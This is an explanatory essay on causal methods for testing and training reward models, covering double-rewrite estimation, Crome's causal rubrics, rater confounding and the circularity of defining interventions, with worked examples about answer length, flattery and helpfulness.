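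The solution is to rewrite the review twice and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o changed the rewritten review back so that it started with a vowel, this time without typos. It again scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was 0. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrite gave increasingly misleading estimates, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

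They ran a similar test on helpfulness with 5,148 answers that people had rated. As they selected answers so that helpful ones were more likely to be complex, the simple comparison showed a growing effect of helpfulness on the score, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant. They also tested several leading reward models and found that much of the models' apparent preference for long answers may be an artifact of the simple comparison.

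The method assumes that unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward is additive, so it does not depend on the attribute or the features that stay fixed. Typo corrections probably satisfy the first assumption, but changes in length may not, at least when the attribute is helpfulness.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for helpfulness and 0.01 points per word. The rewriter cuts 40 words when it makes an answer less helpful and adds 40 when it makes one more helpful. It turns a helpful 100-word answer into an unhelpful 60-word one, then turns that into a helpful 100-word one. The two rewritten versions score 0.6 and 2, so the estimated effect of helpfulness is 1.4 rather than 1, because the second rewrite hasn't cancelled the effect of length.

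Whether the extra 0.4 is an error depends on how helpfulness is defined. If adding information is part of helpfulness, the extra words are part of what is being measured. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that helpfulness is partly subjective and that changing the instruction changes the attribute. RATE therefore most clearly measures the effect of giving a particular rewriting instruction to a particular rewriter. That effect is definite, but people may disagree about whether to call it the effect of helpfulness.

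Some attributes don't apply to certain texts. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues check for such cases by reading the results and use only datasets where the attribute consistently makes sense.

### Training reward models to ignore style

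Other researchers use causal graphs to train reward models as well as to test them. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide the features of an answer into two groups. Causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, determine its quality. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, merely correlate with people's preferences. Their graph assumes that the true reward, R*, depends only on the question Q and the causal attributes C:

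R* = f(Q, C)

Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the causal attributes for each question and then to improve or worsen an answer on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, the short and detailed answers about the egg are equally useless for a question about the French Revolution, so the reward model should not prefer either for its length.

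With one base model, Crome averaged 87.8% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 82.5% for the strongest rival method. Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%, and reasoning questions, where it rose from 87.3% to 94.4%. On a test that rewords answers without changing their meaning, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording. But with another base model, accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 64.8% to 61.7%.

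Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes that an edit changes one causal attribute and leaves the others unchanged, and that no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one. Srivastava and colleagues admit that the second assumption can fail, since making an answer clearer may change its length. They intend the ties on unrelated questions to deal with this.

Those ties can't determine whether brevity is part of helpfulness. Someone who values brevity and someone who values detail can agree that neither answer about the egg helps with the French Revolution and still disagree about which is better for the user's actual question. Crome's treatment of brevity depends on whether the language model lists conciseness as a causal attribute. That list is in effect Crome's definition of quality, and a different language model might write a different one. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker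 model instead, Crome still beat its rivals, but its average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2%.

Related methods make similar choices. Srivastava and colleagues mention an earlier causal reward model that discourages dependence on spurious features that researchers name in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* treats length and flattery as spurious. On mathematics problems, the average reward its model predicts hardly varies with answer length (standard deviation 0.03 across length groups). Ignoring length is sensible if a correct solution is equally good at any length, but less so if readers want a short proof.

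*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* tries to strengthen the link between the user's intention and the reward instead of weakening the links from spurious features. It predicts the prompt from the answer, on the idea that an answer that carries out the user's intention should reveal what the user asked. It then uses the prediction score in training the reward model. This makes the definition of helpfulness more explicit, but it may not suit every helpful answer, since one like "six minutes" could answer many questions.

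### When raters want different things

A causal model of people's preferences doesn't need a node for helpfulness. In *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), the pair of answers is the treatment, the rater's preference is the outcome, and the prompt is a possible confounder. Researchers can set or record all three. They can show a rater any two answers and see which one the rater prefers.

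Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, add a variable C for the rater's own circumstances or objective. Raters often write the prompts, so C influences both the prompt and the preference, which makes it a confounder. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask about specialised topics, which produces technical answers, and also to like technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may wrongly predict that other people would like technical answers too.

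Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage using a version of HH-RLHF in which every answer has labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt. When it always matched, all three of their reward models were less than 55% accurate on combinations absent from training, such as a rater interested in helpfulness judging a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour. Accuracy improved when training included more mismatched examples. It also improved when the network used a separate output for each objective, and again when training discouraged its internal representation from revealing the objective.

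The rater's definition of "helpful" can serve as C. Suppose programmers mostly ask about code and think helpful answers are short, while students mostly ask about history and think helpful answers are detailed. The definition then influences both the question and the preference, so a reward model may learn to score short answers about code higher for everyone. Assigning questions to raters at random would remove this confounding, but the raters would still disagree, and a reward model trained on their average preference would serve some of them badly.

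Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this kind of confounding concerns who judges the answers, not what the answers contain. They treat correlated features of answers as a separate problem, a lack of overlap. For instance, complete answers are seldom concise, so the data contain few answers that are both. In one experiment they increased the correlation between truthfulness and following instructions from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where the two features were negatively correlated. Lack of overlap describes many complaints about length and helpfulness better than confounding does, because it requires no common cause, though it still requires features that can vary separately.

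### When the result decides what counts as an intervention

Even with an agreed definition, someone has to judge whether a rewrite changed only helpfulness. *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, shows how this judgement can go wrong. It opens with a dialogue between two researchers, Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both have a mean of 0, their variances are 1 and 2 respectively, and their covariance is 1. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

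Omar's first attempt raises the variance of B to 7, and Sofia objects that he hasn't set B to 5. On his second attempt B is always 5, but A is always 1, and Sofia objects that he has also intervened on A. On his third attempt B is always 5 and A is distributed as before, and Sofia says she was right.

But Sofia accepts an action as setting B alone only if A stays the same, which is what her model predicts. Someone who thought that B causes A could use their own model's prediction in the same way. Their model predicts that setting B to 5 would give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, so they would reject Omar's third attempt for interfering with A. Both models pass when tested this way, as would any other model that fits the original data.

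Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is hard to avoid this circularity, because it follows from four reasonable rules:

- **Matching:** if an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **No double counting:** an action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **Independence:** whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
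- **No new dependencies:** an action counts as an intervention only if its results respect the independences in the model's graph.

Suppose that an action changes the data and counts as intervention d. The argument is then:

1. By the rule against new dependencies, the results fit the graph, so some intervention b in the model predicts exactly those results.
2. Add b to the interventions under consideration. By the matching rule, the action counts as b.
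3. By independence, it still counts as d.
4. By the rule against double counting, b and d predict the same results, so d's prediction was correct.

An action can therefore count as d only if d's prediction comes true, and no experiment can refute the model.

The same thing can happen with rewritten answers. Suppose a researcher believes that a reward model gives more helpful answers higher scores, but a more helpful version of an answer gets a lower score. The researcher rereads it, decides that it has also become less friendly, and discards it. If the researcher rereads only the rewrites with disappointing scores, the ones that remain will tend to support the belief whether or not it is true.

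Reber and colleagues recommend repeatedly rewriting answers, reading them and improving the instruction. This is safe if people judge the text without checking whether the score moved as expected. Reber and colleagues do use scores to look for side effects, by checking whether rewriting the answers twice restores the original distribution of rewards. But that check doesn't favour any particular answer about helpfulness, so it isn't circular in Sofia's way.

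Crome labels an improved answer as the winner without asking a new rater whether it is better. That is reasonable for producing training data, but those pairs are not evidence that the supposed causal attributes determine preferences, so the evidence for Crome has to come from separate tests.

### Rules that a model can fail

Escaping the circle requires dropping at least one of the four rules. Jørgensen and colleagues offer five alternatives, each with its own drawback.

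The first drops the matching rule and counts only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. A model can then fail. In their version of the cholesterol example, a model fitted to past data predicts that raising average total cholesterol by 1 unit raises a heart-disease score by 0.5. Raising LDL by 1 unit raises the total by the predicted amount but raises the disease score by 2, which refutes the model. Under Sofia's way of judging, the model would have survived, because the action would have counted as interfering directly with heart disease.

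Another alternative counts an action as an intervention on every variable to which it gives a new value, even if it changes several at once. A rewrite that makes an answer more helpful and less friendly would then be a fair test of a claim about helpfulness. This rule would refute many useful models, since most real edits change several things.

A less strict option counts only the simplest action that produces the desired value. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine three positions on the left and three on the right. Two on the left give a reward of +1, and the third, nearest the start, gives −1. A model that records only left or right predicts a two-thirds chance of +1 on the left. If the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three positions at random, the prediction is correct. If the simplest way is the shortest walk, the reward is always −1 and the prediction is wrong. The measure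 of simplicity therefore has to come from outside the model.

Researchers could use the rewrite that changes the fewest words. The flattering answer would then become "Six minutes sounds perfect!", which is correct and as cheerful as before. A rewriter free to change more might produce the detailed answer instead. A reward model could score these two answers very differently, so researchers should choose how to measure the size of an edit before they see any scores.

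The two remaining alternatives are more technical. One lets the interpretation depend on which interventions the model includes, and uses a fixed order of priority when the results match none of those interventions. The other lets interventions create new dependencies between variables, but it can refute a model only if the model's graph lacks an arrow between some pair of variables.

None of these is obviously the right choice for helpfulness. One workable policy is for researchers to write down the definition, the rewriting instruction and the grounds for discarding a rewrite before they look at the scores. If a prediction then fails, people may still disagree about whether the model or the rules were wrong, but they can't change the rules to rescue that result. Jørgensen and colleagues think the issue is especially pressing for language models. Developers might try to make a model more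 honest with human feedback or with a written set of principles, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

### What can be confounded with what

Length and a rater's score are separate variables, and they can be confounded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the answers come from a strong chatbot and half from a weak one. Raters approve of 90% of the strong chatbot's answers and 50% of the weak one's, whatever their length. The strong chatbot writes long answers 80% of the time and the weak one 20% of the time. Raters then approve of 82% of long answers and 58% of short ones. If an editor instead pads or trims the answers, without changing anything else that raters care about, they approve of 70% either way:

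P(approve | long) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(approve | do(long)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The chatbot is a common cause of length and approval, just as air pressure was of the barometer reading and the storm. We have to specify how the editor lengthens an answer, because repeating a point and adding a useful fact may affect approval differently.

Flattery can be a definite variable too, if it means agreeing with the user's stated opinion. A researcher can set it without changing the answer by changing the user's opinion. If the user had planned to boil the egg for six minutes, the answer "Six minutes" would agree with the user and be just as correct. If raters score the same answer higher when it agrees with the user, agreement affects their scores. Agreement and approval could also be confounded, for example if knowledgeable users are more likely both to have the right opinion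 and to recognise a correct answer.

The relation between length and helpfulness depends on how "helpful" is defined. If it means "correct", the two can vary separately, and the choice of chatbot might confound them. If it means "correct and shorter than 20 words", and 70% of answers are correct at every length, then 70% of short answers are helpful and no long ones are. Assigning lengths at random would not change this difference, because being short is part of being helpful. There is then no confounder to remove, and the claim that "length was confounded with helpfulness" has no definite meaning.

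Many real cases lie between these two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that how concise an answer should be depends on the task, and that a summary should probably be more concise than a story. Suppose the reward is −(c − γ)², where c is an answer's conciseness and γ is the best level for the task, say 0.8 for a summary and 0.3 for a story. Raising c from 0.3 to 0.8 increases a summary's reward from −0.25 to 0 and lowers a story's from 0 to −0.25. A reward model that had learned to ignore length as a spurious feature would miss both changes.
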